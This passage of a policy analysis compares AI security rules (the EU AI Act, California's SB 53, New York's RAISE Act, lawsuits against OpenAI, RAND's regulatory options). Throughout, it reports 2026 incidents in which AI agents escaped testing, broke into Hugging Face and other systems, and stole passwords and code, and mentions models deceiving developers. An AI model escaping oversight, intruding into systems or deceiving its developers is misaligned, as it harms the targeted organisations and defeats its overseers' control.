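| EU AI Act | Protect the most capable models and their hardware from cyberattack; assess risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | Requests for information |
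| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report the gravest incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | A lawsuit against OpenAI, built on older laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | Not yet in force |

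Illinois has gone further on checking. Its SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028.

### Europe's duty to protect models

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies its strictest rules for models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must test them, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not automatically exempt its developer.

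The Act requires an "adequate" level of protection but does not define "adequate". In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that fills part of this gap. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they obey the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed.

Companies that follow the code's chapter on safety and security must name the attackers their protections should stop, including non-state outsiders and the company's own insiders. This is an advance, because neither OpenAI's nor Meta's framework named any attacker in December 2025. Each company can still largely decide how far to guard against states.

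The code also sets a reporting deadline, which the joint pledges lack. A company must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, so it could have met the deadline and still reported two weeks after the attack began.

### The Commission's first questions

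Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

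The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

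It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though the AI Office can fine it for a misleading reply. This has mattered little so far because the companies that received the security questions replied.

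Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and Virkkunen said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

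On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information.

Any such case will face a legal difficulty, because the AI Act has exemptions for research and an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, Europe's strictest rules would not cover the stage of development at which the 2026 breaches happened.

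The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, and point out that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which may help a little. The ordinary complaints tool will not help, because it excludes the duties on model developers. A hospital attacked by an AI agent, for example, would need another way to complain about the agent's maker.

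### Laws that let companies write the rules

SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall between a pledge and detailed regulation. Each company writes its own safety framework, and the law requires the company to publish and follow it. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer must describe how it secures its unreleased model weights, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Gallagher says legislators adopted this form because they had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed.

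Even so, the change matters because California can now take a company to court for ignoring its framework. Under the Seoul commitments, the company risked only criticism. But the $1 million penalty is small for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, which takes in that much in less than half an hour. The EU's 3% penalty would cost the same company $600 million.

The main weakness is that a company can satisfy the law with a less detailed policy than its voluntary one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply. Gallagher found that this framework was much less detailed than Anthropic's existing safety policy and set out tiers of risk without attaching binding protections to them. Anthropic is therefore legally required to follow only the vague framework, and its detailed policy remains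 voluntary.

Keeping the two documents apart is defensible, because if every ambitious goal became a legal duty, a company's lawyers would advise it to set fewer goals. But the separation also means that the public has legal protection only for the promises the company finds easiest to keep.

Illinois's audits may not solve this. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to meet. If the Illinois auditors also measure each company against its own framework, they will catch companies that break their own rules but not companies whose rules are weak.

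SB 53's reporting duty has a gap too. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if somebody dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They might not have to report an agent that steals passwords and private code without hurting anyone.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, thinks the lack of detail may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best protections. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't think the companies should either. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar arrangement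 for AI. The government would set the results it wants and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. This seems better than leaving the standards to either legislators or the companies, but no such body exists yet.

The state laws may also not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their victory probably makes the state laws harder to override, but a new federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome his veto.

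### Suing companies over what they said

The largest American case so far relies on laws with no provisions on AI. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition law, which forbids misleading business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its tests, while it removed protections from its models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

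If the state wins, voluntary promises will carry more legal weight than they seem to. A company that makes a pledge it knows is false could be liable for misleading people.

The investigation has already produced new information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks.

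California wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It could be far larger if the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. OpenAI may have more to fear from the state's other requests. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

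OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Both points are partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Other cases are at an early stage:

- In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business.
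- Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.
- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

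The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it could in principle do nationally what California is attempting. But if courts punish companies for overstating their safeguards, some may say less about them, which would make voluntary pledges even harder to check.

### RAND's evidence from other security rules

RAND's report on governing AI security, by Mitch and colleagues, examines American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and the security profession. They concluded that, to work, such rules need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance.

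A legal duty may not change much unless somebody checks that it is met. The US health department at first relied mainly on healthcare organisations to assess their own protection of patients' records. When it audited a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The defence department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but auditors found in 2019 that some did not even use multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. SB 53 has the same weakness, because it leaves companies largely to judge whether they have followed their own frameworks.

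Regulators need staff to check compliance. The health-records rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point was 60. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, but it would need people who understand how to secure a frontier model, and the companies can pay those people much more than a regulator can.

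The best argument for moving from pledges to law comes from the electricity industry. An industry group ran voluntary standards for the power grid for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. The group itself then pressed Congress for legal powers, which it received in 2005.

RAND also found plenty of support for the critics of regulation:

- The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants found it irrelevant.
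- Delays in approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use services without approval.
- Security experts warned that companies under rigid rules may complete a checklist and assume they are safe.
- Some small firms gave up defence work because they couldn't afford to comply.

Binding rules can also disappear. The law behind the chemical-plant standards expired in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce them.

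From these cases, Mitch and colleagues developed four options for AI. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new law, with inspections, government break-in tests, fines and power to suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Companies meet security standards in order to sell AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
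| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, and outside auditors check its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own protections; the government shares intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first option would cover every developer of high-risk models and could require protection against state hackers. A common legal standard would also remove the companies' excuse that their rivals might not match such protection.

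Approval for federal use might be the easiest to introduce, since it needs a change in purchasing policy, not a new law. But a company that found the standard too expensive could stop selling to the government, so officials might hesitate to set it high.

RAND says the choice should depend on how dangerous people think the models are. In 2025 its researchers noted that there was little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing serious harm to society. The breaches of 2026 provide some precedent, though the known damage was limited. They strengthen the case for inspections more than for any particular technical standard, because an inspector could have found most of the failures by asking whether anyone was monitoring the tests.

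### Protection for sharing warnings

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 helps companies cooperate but doesn't require them to. It protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical details of threats, such as an intruder's methods, with one another or with the government.

Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025, and it will lapse again unless Congress renews it. Without it, companies could still share warnings, but their lawyers might want to review each one first. During an attack, a delay of a few days could increase the damage. Renewal would be a small step that supports the companies' promises to share what they learn, but it would not require them to share anything. The law also protects general discussion of a model's dangerous abilities less clearly than details of a particular attack.

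### Rules and pledges compared

The best argument for rules is that they cover companies that won't volunteer. Meta declined to sign the EU's code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to its models. Arab48 reports that the Commission's August requests also went to Chinese companies, none of which signed the White House accord.

Binding rules take longer to put in place than voluntary commitments. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not fine a model developer until 2026. The first deadlines in the White House accord fell within weeks, though they were mostly for appointments and plans.

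The objection about small firms is weaker here than in defence contracting. SB 53 applies its fullest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and any company with the money to train a frontier model can also afford a compliance team. The burden would be a more serious problem if legislators extended the same duties to small companies that only adapt somebody else's model.

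It is harder to tell whether any of these laws has improved security. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 11 months after the AI Act's duties began to apply and six months after SB 53 took effect. The incident shows that a company can be under a legal duty and still leave its tests unwatched. It was not a full test of the AI Act, however, because the Commission could not yet impose fines.

RAND could not determine which of the regimes it studied produced the best security, because too little data is public. The AI Office, which already receives incident reports from several companies, could avoid repeating that problem by publishing how many days each company took to notice each incident. A shorter delay would be a sign of better monitoring. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because a rise might only mean that companies had become better at detecting incidents.
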